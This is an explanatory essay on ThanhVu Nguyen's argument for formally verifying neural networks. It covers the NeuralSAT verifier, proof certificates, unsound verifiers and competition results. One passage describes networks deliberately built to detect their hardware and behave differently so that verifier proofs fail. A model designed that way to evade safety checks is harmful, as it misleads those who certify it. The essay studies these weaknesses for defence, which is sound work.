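# ThanhVu Nguyen's case for formal guarantees on neural networks as a safety tool

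## Why Nguyen asks for proof as well as testing

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Its methods come from formal verification, which computer scientists developed for ordinary programs. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) argues for extending these methods to deep networks because the networks are fragile and often behave in surprising ways, and because people need a guarantee in many settings.

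ThanhVu Nguyen, an associate professor of computer science at George Mason University in Virginia, worked on program analysis and repair before turning to neural networks. His best-known earlier work, GenProg, automatically repairs bugs in programs of up to a million lines. In his *Research and Teaching Statement* of 2023, he dates his work on "Safe AI" to 2022. He applied to the US National Science Foundation in July of that year for a CAREER award, a five-year research grant, to build a verifier called NeuralSAT. It was his third and last try, and he had written only one short paper on the topic. The foundation granted him about $510,000. He has since published the application with notes in the margin, as *ThanhVu Nguyen's Annotated NSF CAREER'23 Proposal*. The proposal and the slides of a lecture from March 2024 contain most of his case.

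### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by numerical weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most popular activation function is ReLU, defined as max(x, 0), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples.

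Nguyen uses the same toy network in the proposal and the lecture. Two inputs, x1 and x2, feed two neurons, x3 and x4, which feed one output, x5:

x3 = ReLU(−x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1)

x5 = x3 − x4 − 1

The neuron x4 is also a ReLU, so its value never falls below zero.

A property is a statement of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". For example, the toy network has the property that whenever x1 is between −1 and 1 and x2 is between −2 and 2, the output x5 is at most 0. This is easy to prove by hand. The sum inside x3 is largest at x1 = −1 and x2 = −2, where it equals 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so x3 never exceeds 1. Since x4 is never negative, x5 cannot exceed 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. This proof covers all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

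Refuting a property takes much less than proving it, because a single counterexample is enough. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but gives an output that violates Q. For the claim that x5 is always above 0 on the same rectangle, Nguyen offers x1 = 0 and x2 = −2, where x5 is −1.

With hundreds of neurons, the bounds alone rarely settle the question, so a program called a verifier has to search for a proof or a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property in its class. Nguyen's proposal describes fast methods that give correct proofs but sometimes raise false alarms. It also reports that mature verifiers can be unsound and declare false properties proved. Unsoundness is the worse fault for safety, because a false proof can put a faulty network into an aircraft, while a false alarm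 wastes an engineer's time.

A verifier can also be sound on paper but unsound as a running program. *DeepSafe* (2017), a study of robustness checking, describes Reluplex, an influential early verifier, as sound and complete. But *Reluplex* (2017), the paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues that introduced the verifier, says that the program rounds its numbers to save time and that its safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

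### The argument from testing to proof

Nguyen starts by comparing neural networks to ordinary software. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) write in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that networks can have bugs and suffer attacks, just as human-written programs can. In the proposal, a bug is, for instance, an unexpected result on an input unlike the training data. In an attack, an adversary makes a small change to the input and the network misclassifies it. An imperfect sensor can cause the same error without an adversary.

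Nguyen (2024), in *Improving the Reliability and Safety of Systems*, reproduces a page of examples from a 2020 survey by Huang, Kroening, Ruan and others. Noise too faint for a person to see made a diagnosis system classify a benign tumour as malignant. Changing one pixel in a picture of a traffic light made a network confuse green and red. Two misspelt words in a medical record changed a classifier's result from positive to negative.

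Nguyen writes on a slide that a well-trained network with, for example, 97% accuracy is fine for most tasks, but not for self-driving cars or for avoiding midair collisions. Another problem is that accuracy is an average over a set of test inputs, so it doesn't show where the errors are, and an attacker can search for them.

Nguyen notes on his slide that testing can find counterexamples, and that adversarial attacks are one way to do it. But he also cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's maxim that testing can show that errors exist, never that they are absent. Suppose someone claims that x3 in the toy network never exceeds 0.9. The claim is false, but only in a triangle that covers one part in 800 of the rectangle, next to the corner where x1 = −1 and x2 = −2. A tester who draws 100 inputs at random will miss the triangle about 88% of the time. Attack programs use better search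 methods, but when they find nothing, the tester still does not know whether the fault is absent or just well hidden.

A proof removes the doubt that testing leaves about a given property. Nguyen makes this point with a slide reproducing a page from a 2019 paper by Kazak and colleagues, who observe that a single verification query can give guarantees for infinitely many inputs, including inputs absent from both the training and test data.

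Finally, Nguyen points to precedent, telling his students that formal methods are already used in avionics, medical devices, Windows and Amazon's cloud. In his research statement, he adds that Amazon runs Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, billions of times a day for privacy and security checks. This is good evidence that proofs about code are practical for engineers, but it only partly applies to networks. Networks are easier in one respect. Kazak and colleagues point out that a network consists of a few kinds of simple arithmetic operation, so there is a procedure that always reaches an answer, which is often not true of hand-written programs. The difficulty is the time verification can take. Nguyen gives the complexity as O(2^N) for N neurons, so in the worst case each extra neuron doubles the work, and he calls scalability a "huge problem".

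### A rule for aircraft

The safety property on Nguyen's slides comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally used a lookup table that matched sensor readings to advice. The table took more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice. Four are turns, weak or strong, to the left or right, and the fifth is "clear of conflict", which means "do nothing". Katz and colleagues explain that the lowest score marks the best action.

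Nguyen's rule reads:

intruder distance ≥ 55,947 and own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60 ⇒ score for "do nothing" ≤ τ

Here τ is a fixed threshold. The slide gives no units, but in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues list distances in feet and speeds in feet per second. In those units, the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and moving at no more than 18 metres per second, while the aircraft carrying the system flies slightly faster than sound. The documentation for CAISAR, another verification tool, gives the same rule with a distance of 55,947.691 and cites the Reluplex paper as its source.

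Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient, because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs and can give a wrong answer for an input between any two that were tested.

Nguyen words the rule as saying that if the intruder is distant and much slower than us, "then we do nothing". The formula only caps the score for doing nothing. Another action could still have a lower score, and the system would then advise a turn, so proving the formula does not prove the rule as worded.

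### Who writes the property

That small gap is part of a larger difficulty, where the analogy with ordinary software looks weakest. A verifier can check a payroll program against the tax rules. But engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like. So the property people would most like to prove, that the network recognises pedestrians, cannot be written as a formula. Nguyen does not address this objection directly in the slides or the proposal, where the user gives the verifier both the network and the property.

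This problem is less severe for ACAS Xu because its networks imitate a table. When Katz and colleagues found an input on which one network broke a rule about large vertical separations, they could compare its answer with the table, call the discrepancy an error and plan to retrain. Few networks have such a reference, and even for ACAS Xu, people got a rule wrong. Under that rule, "do nothing" should never have the worst score of the five options when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the rule needed changing.

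The ACAS Xu rules also cover only a single instant, whereas a collision develops over time. Each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course, which affects the next inputs and even which network runs next. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues consider it much more important to show that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other during an encounter. That requires analysing the networks together with the motion of both aircraft.

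For images, researchers usually fall back on local robustness, which means the network should keep its classification for every input within a set distance of one given input. Nguyen's version allows each pixel to differ by at most 0.1. Much of the appeal of this property is that researchers can state it without defining what a pedestrian is. Robustness does not imply correctness, though, since a network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust. If the network misclassifies the original image, a proof of robustness guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every image within the set distance.

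Such a neighbourhood also leaves out some of the conditions that worry Nguyen. In George Mason University's *Boom crash* (2023), a news story about his grant, he warns that a faulty network could send a car off the road in bad weather or on ice. Snow changes many pixels in a camera image by far more than 0.1. Someone would have to write a different property for snow, and it is not clear what that would be.

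Nguyen could fairly reply that ordinary software is less well specified than the contrast suggests. His research statement describes a "specification burden": developers often do not write down what their programs should do, and so cannot use existing verification tools. He has spent much of his career on this problem. His tool DIG infers the rules a program appears to follow by analyzing its runs.

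The proposal applies the idea to neural networks. In a pilot study, Nguyen and his students trained a small network to imitate breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, and converted it by hand into a simpler kind of network. They then used a tool called Prophecy to extract properties from it. Among the resulting formulas, they recognised the rule that a node the search has already visited will not be the next one visited. They knew this rule was right because breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm. With a pedestrian detector, an inferred rule would only describe what the network does, and a person would still have to judge whether the network should behave that way.

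The better reply, to my mind the decisive one for aircraft, is that a guarantee need not be total to be worth having.

On his slide, Nguyen promises only that a system has no errors of a "specific type". Engineers don't need to define good flying to know that a distant, slow intruder calls for no drastic manoeuvre. Proving that the system never calls for one in that situation rules out one kind of failure completely.

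### What Nguyen means by "AI safety"

Nguyen uses the phrase "AI safety" and its variants freely. The lecture's outline has the heading "AI Safety Verification", his *Curriculum Vitae* lists "safety of AI" among his research interests, and in autumn 2023 he taught a graduate course, *CS-695/SWE-699*, under the title "AI Safety and Assurance". In these texts he is concerned with faults in deployed neural networks and attacks on them. The harms he names are physical and immediate. He told the university's news service that where AI controls aeroplanes or autonomous vehicles, "any mistake could prove fatal". In the proposal, he claims that the work will make systems containing neural networks more reliable, and the public safer as a result.

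"AI safety" often refers to the danger that very capable AI systems might pursue harmful aims or escape human control. Nguyen does not discuss catastrophic risk or the alignment of large language models in his lecture slides, his proposal or the research plans in his statement. In his notes on the proposal, he mentions ChatGPT as a tool he would now use to improve the writing. The news items on his George Mason University profile, which run to December 2025, are about GenProg, the grant and NeuralSAT's competition results. Duong, his doctoral student and NeuralSAT's main developer, lists joint papers from 2025 and 2026 on robustness, on verifying networks piece by piece, and on checking the proofs that verifiers produce.

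## How NeuralSAT finds a proof and how the proof is checked

NeuralSAT proves a property by searching exhaustively for a counterexample and finding none. It combines the network's equations, the input condition P, and the negation of the output condition Q into one formula. An input that satisfies the formula is a counterexample, and NeuralSAT returns "sat", short for satisfiable. If no input can satisfy the formula, it returns "unsat" and the property holds.

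The ReLU neurons make this formula hard to solve because they can be active or inactive in many combinations, which researchers call activation patterns. An active neuron passes its sum on unchanged, and an inactive one outputs zero. Both rules are linear, so the network reduces to linear equations for any one pattern. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear equations and inequalities, can then quickly establish whether a solution exists.

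### The search

Duong and colleagues adapted NeuralSAT's search from DPLL(T), the algorithm inside Z3 and similar solvers. DPLL stands for the four people who introduced its core in 1961, and T stands for "theory", which here means the arithmetic of the network. NeuralSAT gives each ReLU neuron a true/false variable, true for active and false for inactive, and then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an undecided neuron and guesses its status, preferring neurons that would do most to tighten the bounds on the output.
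2. It fills in every value that follows logically from the guesses and from the clauses recorded so far. A clause is a rule such as "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active".
3. It tests the guesses against the arithmetic. Linear programming shows whether they are consistent with each other, with P and with the violation of Q. Abstraction then gives bounds on the output and on the undecided neurons. If the output bounds leave no room for a violation, the guesses have led to a contradiction.
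4. After a contradiction, it traces which guesses were responsible, records a clause that rules out that combination, and goes back to an earlier point in the search.

NeuralSAT returns "unsat" when a contradiction remains and it has no guesses left to undo. It returns "sat" when every neuron has a status and the arithmetic still has a solution.

Recording clauses, or "clause learning", saves work because a contradiction often has little to do with the most recent guesses. In an example from Duong and colleagues, the third guess makes neuron 5 inactive and the sixth makes neuron 1 active. Existing clauses then force neurons 3 and 4 to be active, which another clause forbids. Tracing the conflict backwards shows that only the guesses about neurons 1 and 5 caused it. NeuralSAT records that neuron 1 must be inactive or neuron 5 active, returns to the third guess, and immediately sets neuron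 1 to inactive. It will never try the failed combination again, whatever it guesses about the other neurons.

Reluplex and Planet, two early verifiers, also used constraint solving, but they moved the choice between active and inactive into the arithmetic part of the solver and so lost most of the benefit of clause learning. NeuralSAT can also restart when a search takes too long, for instance after 300 partial patterns or 50 seconds. It then tries the neurons in a different order but keeps the clauses it has learned. On one hard benchmark, clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems.

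### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between −1 and 1:

a = ReLU(x1 + x2)

b = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = a + b

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5, so NeuralSAT looks for an input with y > 2.5.

The simplest abstraction gives each neuron an interval. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the property, partly because the abstraction treats a and b as unrelated, although both depend on the same inputs.

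A tighter abstraction, the triangle relaxation, keeps track of that link. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1, which joins its two ends. This line and the lines 0 and z below the graph enclose a triangle. So a ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding the two gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. This bound still doesn't rule out a violation, so NeuralSAT has to guess.

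Suppose NeuralSAT guesses that a is inactive. Then a = 0 and y = b, which is at most 2. That contradicts y > 2.5, so it records the clause "a is active" and undoes the guess.

With a active, a equals x1 + x2 exactly, but b still has only its triangle bound. The sum is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. NeuralSAT therefore splits on b:

- If b is inactive, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
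- If b is active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

Both cases contradict y > 2.5. No pattern is left, and the answer is unsat.

The claim y ≤ 1.5 can be refuted without any of this, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 both neurons output 1 and y is 2. In *NeuralSAT*, a paper on a later version of the tool, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer explain that the tool runs attack programs before the main search to find such counterexamples quickly.

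### Fewer guesses

Nguyen's worst case of 2^N comes from counting activation patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it has up to 2 × 10^90 patterns. One contradiction can eliminate a huge number of them, as in the example, where the contradiction that followed the guess about a eliminated half. But contradictions may not come early. If the bounds stay too loose until nearly every neuron has a status, the search has to visit a large share of the patterns. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every network.

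In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of guesses by looking for stable neurons. A neuron is stable if it is active for every input still under consideration, or inactive for every one. In their four-neuron example, abstraction puts the sum entering one neuron between −0.16 and 0.9, so the neuron could be active or inactive. Linear programming narrows the range to between 0 and 0.9, so the neuron must be active. That cuts the possible patterns from 16 to 8 without a guess. Each guess narrows the set of inputs, so more neurons can become stable as the search goes on.

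Stabilisation takes extra computation because NeuralSAT must solve an optimisation problem to tighten each neuron's bounds. It therefore tries only a limited number of neurons at a time, starting with those that have a bound close to zero.

The same paper introduced parallel search. When NeuralSAT splits on a neuron, it now explores the active and inactive cases at the same time, so it no longer loses time by trying the wrong one first. Parallel search and stabilisation help each other, because stabilisation leaves fewer branches and the processors can cover a larger share of them. On a set of deliberately hard problems, the NeuralSAT developers report that parallel search alone solved 17, adding stabilisation raised that to 38, and adding restarts raised it to 48. They report that the full combination solved 12 times as many problems as the original NeuralSAT. The worst-case running time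 is still exponential, but the improved program reaches it less often.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

When a verifier answers "sat", anyone can run the network on the counterexample and see whether the output violates the property. An "unsat" answer has no counterexample to check, so the user has to trust the verifier. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) points out that leading verifiers have about 20,000 lines of code.

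Nguyen found this trust misplaced when he tested Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, for his 2022 proposal. Marabou refuted a true property on three ACAS Xu networks and proved a false one on two. The false property was that "do nothing" should never have the worst score.

NeuralSAT's implementation has also been unsound, although its developers describe the algorithm as sound and complete. On the tool's project page, they acknowledge that bugs in their code produced unsound results at VNN-COMP 2023, the yearly verification competition, and blame these for its fourth place.

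The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). It cannot catch every wrong answer, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If verifiers disagree, the one that answered "sat" must produce a valid counterexample, or the "unsat" answer stands. A wrong "unsat" answer that no rival refutes therefore earns full points.

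Independent checks matter more now that AI systems write verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a report that Nguyen co-wrote, describes Vibecheck, a verifier that came second in the competition. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. If each of Vibecheck's proofs came with evidence that another program could check, users would not need to trust its code.

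### Proof certificates

A proof certificate is evidence of this kind. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) states that with certificates, developers only have to verify the checker instead of the verifier, which is usually too complex to verify.

Marabou produced proof certificates before NeuralSAT did. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues record the search as a tree and attach to each final case the numbers needed to show a contradiction. By Farkas's lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1, so a checker only has to compute the sum using the recorded weights.

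These certificates can take up a great deal of memory because they store many intermediate steps. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that a verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations while it produces them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports an algorithm that shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average and shortens checking by 30% to 88%. Isac and colleagues note, however, that there may be no way to give every true property a reasonably short proof, and that finding one would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

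Nguyen's proposal planned to build certificates from NeuralSAT's learned clauses. The format that he, Duong and Dwyer presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 is simpler and leaves the clauses out. They call it APTP, for "activation pattern tree proof". A certificate declares the variables, states P and the opposite of Q, and lists the cases in which the verifier found a contradiction. For the worked example, with "sum" meaning the value that enters the ReLU, the list would be:

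- sum of a < 0
- sum of a ≥ 0 and sum of b < 0
- sum of a ≥ 0 and sum of b ≥ 0

The certificate omits the network's weights, which the checker reads from the network file, and the bounds the verifier calculated. Any verifier that splits on neurons can produce such a list with little extra work, since it visits these cases anyway. The team added the format to NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, a leading competing verifier.

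The checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the cases form a complete tree, in which every split has both an active and an inactive branch. Without this check, a verifier could get a false property certified by omitting the case that contains the counterexample. For each case, the checker combines the network's equations, P, the opposite of Q and the listed neuron statuses. Each neuron whose status the case leaves open gets a variable that can only be 0 or 1, so the equations describe the network exactly. The checker passes these constraints to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. If Gurobi finds that every case is impossible, the checker certifies the proof.

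Checking can be slow because the checker has to redo the arithmetic in every case. It saves time by using stabilisation and checking cases in parallel. It also tests whether a contradiction already holds one level higher in the tree and, if so, skips the neighbouring case. Stabilisation and this pruning together let it solve 46% more problems.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer tested APTPchecker on 400 true local robustness properties of 16 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for finding, writing and checking each proof. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports that NeuralSAT and APTPchecker completed 363 problems, while Marabou and its checker completed 70. The verifiers' speed may explain much of that gap. The team's conference slides give a fairer comparison, on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with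 APTPchecker.

Across different verifiers and settings, APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs it received. The rest are not necessarily wrong, but their users must trust the verifier. A proof's structure also affects how hard it is to check. NeuralSAT's certificates had a median of 36 cases, compared with 180 for α,β-CROWN's, but NeuralSAT's individual cases were harder to check.

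The tests left out ACAS Xu. Its networks have only five inputs, and for such networks NeuralSAT splits input ranges instead of neurons. So although Nguyen uses an aircraft rule to explain why proof matters, the published results do not show the checker working on the aircraft networks. The paper's version of the checker also did not support residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. The team calls this a straightforward engineering limitation.

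### What the checker takes on trust

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of code, so people can inspect it far more easily than a verifier. The team gives a mathematical argument that the checker's algorithm is correct. They also tested a version cut to about 100 lines, with a made-up condition in place of Gurobi's answer, using CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program. CrossHair confirmed the required behaviour on 58 paths before it ran out of time. The test supports the logic of the main loop but does not cover the optimisations or the arithmetic.

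The arithmetic depends on Gurobi, which the team assumes to be correct. They defend this assumption as standard practice for proof checkers and suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. The safeguard looks necessary, because Brix and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which Marabou gave unsound answers on a set of image-recognition networks. Marabou had passed the problems to Gurobi, which reported "infeasible" where counterexamples should have existed. APTPchecker relies on that kind of answer. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi, so the same fault could cause errors in both the verifier and its checker.

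Marabou's certificates have an advantage here because checking them takes only simple arithmetic. Researchers have written a checker for them in Imandra, a language that supports precise calculation and formal proofs about programs. More precise checking is slower, and APTPchecker's results come from faster, less precise checking.

A certificate also cannot show that the user stated the right property, or that every program read it the same way. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for properties, lacked a well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own program to read it, and these programs differed in subtle ways. A new version with a formal grammar came out in 2026.

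### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even a flawless certificate describes a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

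Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors, for example by calculating with intervals wide enough to contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough, because the deployed network's output can differ from the exact result. They also argue that guarantees about the deployed network take much more computation.

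Since the researchers designed these networks to deceive, the attack does not show that ordinary networks often violate the properties proved about them. The attack matters most when a user receives a network from someone with a reason to hide a fault. With a network from a trusted source, a safety margin helps. The worked example shows that y is at most 2, while the property only requires it to be at most 2.5, and rounding errors in a few additions of small numbers cannot exceed that 0.5 margin. In a large network, someone would have to calculate how far the errors can grow. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is part of recent work on guarantees that account for rounding.

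Rounding even complicates checking a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one verifier could then prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but the result does not count against a rival's proof. These rules make the verdicts repeatable, but the organisers acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may still fail on a different computer.

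## Which networks and which properties have been verified

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, provides the fullest record of what verifiers can do. In July 2026, 13 tools entered its main track, which had 24 benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The track had 3,373 instances on 467 networks. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

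### NeuralSAT's record in the competition

α,β-CROWN won in 2026 with 2,344 points. Vibecheck scored 2,279, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, 1,814, and NeuralSAT 1,726, which put it fourth. NeuralSAT solved 78% of the instances, proving 1,639 properties and refuting 998. α,β-CROWN solved 94%. Many instances were easy, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs one attack and one quick calculation of bounds, solved 46%.

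NeuralSAT lost third place because of penalties. Ladner and colleagues count 94 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample: 86 on safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, and 8 on SoundnessBench, which contains well-hidden counterexamples meant to expose unsound verifiers. NeuralSAT scored zero on both benchmarks. If the 94 answers had counted as timeouts, it would have had about 1,866 points, more than PyRAT. The count of 94 doesn't separate two faults of very different severity, declaring a false property proved and reporting a violation without a valid counterexample, so it doesn't show how often, if ever, NeuralSAT "proved" something false.

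A year earlier, NeuralSAT came second to α,β-CROWN (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Both years' entries list the same version of its code. If that is accurate, NeuralSAT fell to fourth because its rivals improved or because the 2026 rules on counterexamples were stricter.

Two teams claim second place in the 2024 competition. CEA-List claims it for PyRAT in *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition*, and a biography of Duong in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) claims it for NeuralSAT. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) give two rankings in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The original ranking puts NeuralSAT last of eight with zero points, because its counterexamples were in a slightly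 different format from the one required and the scoring program counted each as a wrong answer. On the ACAS Xu networks, for example, NeuralSAT earned 1,380 points for 138 proofs and lost 6,900 for 46 misformatted counterexamples. After the organisers fixed the problem, NeuralSAT was second with 1,113 points and PyRAT third with 1,001, as shown in an appendix that Nguyen's team cites as the "updated results". The corrected ranking is the better measure of what the tools could do, though PyRAT did finish second under the rules as first applied.

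Nguyen competes in VNN-COMP, which he also helps to organise. He co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 reports, and he and Linhan Li proposed one of the 2026 benchmarks. Such overlap is normal for the contest. Other co-authors of the 2026 report work on Vibecheck, CORA and NNV, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost and publish the result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can recalculate the scores.

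Outsiders cannot always check a verifier's answers. On a benchmark of 200 questions about vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, a tool called ACT returned "unsat" (meaning the property holds) every time and received the full 100 points. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the properties and received 61.5. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Nobody has shown that ACT's answers on the 77 properties α,β-CROWN did not prove are wrong, but ACT returned 10 incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

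In the competition's smaller, extended track, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties of a cruise controller, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property was credited as both proved and refuted, which the competition's tolerance for borderline counterexamples allows. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require a checkable proof with every "unsat" (property holds) answer.

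### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The 2026 results show that the size of the largest network a verifier has handled means little unless the property it checked is also given. Developers often use that size to describe a verifier's reach. "Inputs" below are the values that a property allows to vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by NeuralSAT |
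|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 63 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 136 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

ACAS Xu has 10 properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 instances. When researchers first tried to verify them, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. Nguyen's rule about a distant, slow intruder is one of the 10 properties, and these tools prove it for all 45 networks. Solving an instance means determining whether the property holds, and in 47 of the 186 it does not.

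VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of the questions about it let only one pixel change, while the hardest let all 150,528 input values change. When few inputs can change, most neurons' values barely change, so those neurons are stable and the verifier doesn't have to guess their states. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet verifiers left many more of their questions unanswered. Their questions let every input value change, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound tightly than ReLU. The designers also left out the questions that a simple method could answer.

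Li and Nguyen's own benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes the point most directly. It rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but proofs become harder. Suppose a neuron is always active, so that it simply passes on its sum z. The same value can be written as

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z)

for any number t. If t lies in the middle of z's range, the new form has two neurons that can each be active or inactive, where the old one had no uncertain neuron. NeuralSAT solved 108 of the 120 ReluSplitter instances, and α,β-CROWN solved them all.

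The phrase "millions of neurons" appears in Nguyen's slides, while NeuralSAT's repository has "millions of parameters". These are very different quantities. An ACAS Xu network, for example, has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. VGG16 has millions of both, since its standard layers contain about 13.5 million ReLU neurons. For most other networks in the competition, only the claim about parameters could be true.

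In their 2025 paper on NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues tested the tool on 340 networks with between 200 and 68 million parameters. The upper figure matches the largest network in an image-generation benchmark whose properties vary only five inputs. They mention 2,058 properties, but their results add up to 2,277 solved instances (1,296 proved and 981 refuted), probably because one property can apply to several networks, as with ACAS Xu. Nearly half of the solved instances (1,059) come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters.

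In the paper's comparison, α,β-CROWN solved 2,280 instances, three more than NeuralSAT, but its developers had adjusted ten settings on average to suit each benchmark. With its default settings, it solved 1,846. NeuralSAT used the same settings for every benchmark. Nguyen's team ran this test itself, on its own machine and with its own time limit, so it is weaker evidence than a competition result. Still, the default results may matter more than the ranking to an engineer with a new network, because no settings have been tuned for it.

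### What local robustness guarantees

Most of the image benchmarks ask about local robustness. Let x⁰ be an image, c the label the network gives it, and N_j(x) the network's score for label j on an image x. The network is locally robust at x⁰ within distance ε if

|x_i − x⁰_i| ≤ ε for every input value i ⇒ N_c(x) > N_j(x) for every other label j

In the vision-transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, or one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Each image has 3,072 values, and each value can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, so one proof covers up to 3^3,072 digital images, or about 10^1,465. No tester could try them all, which makes this a clear example of Nguyen's case for proof. But nearly all of the roughly 10^7,398 possible images of that size are not covered by the proof, including a photograph of the same object taken a moment later.

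Since c may be the wrong label, researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network labels 83.5% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255. Another network of the same design, trained for ε = 8/255, labels 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Training for robustness to larger changes thus lowered ordinary accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. Even 8/255 is less than a third of the 0.1 in Nguyen's lecture example.

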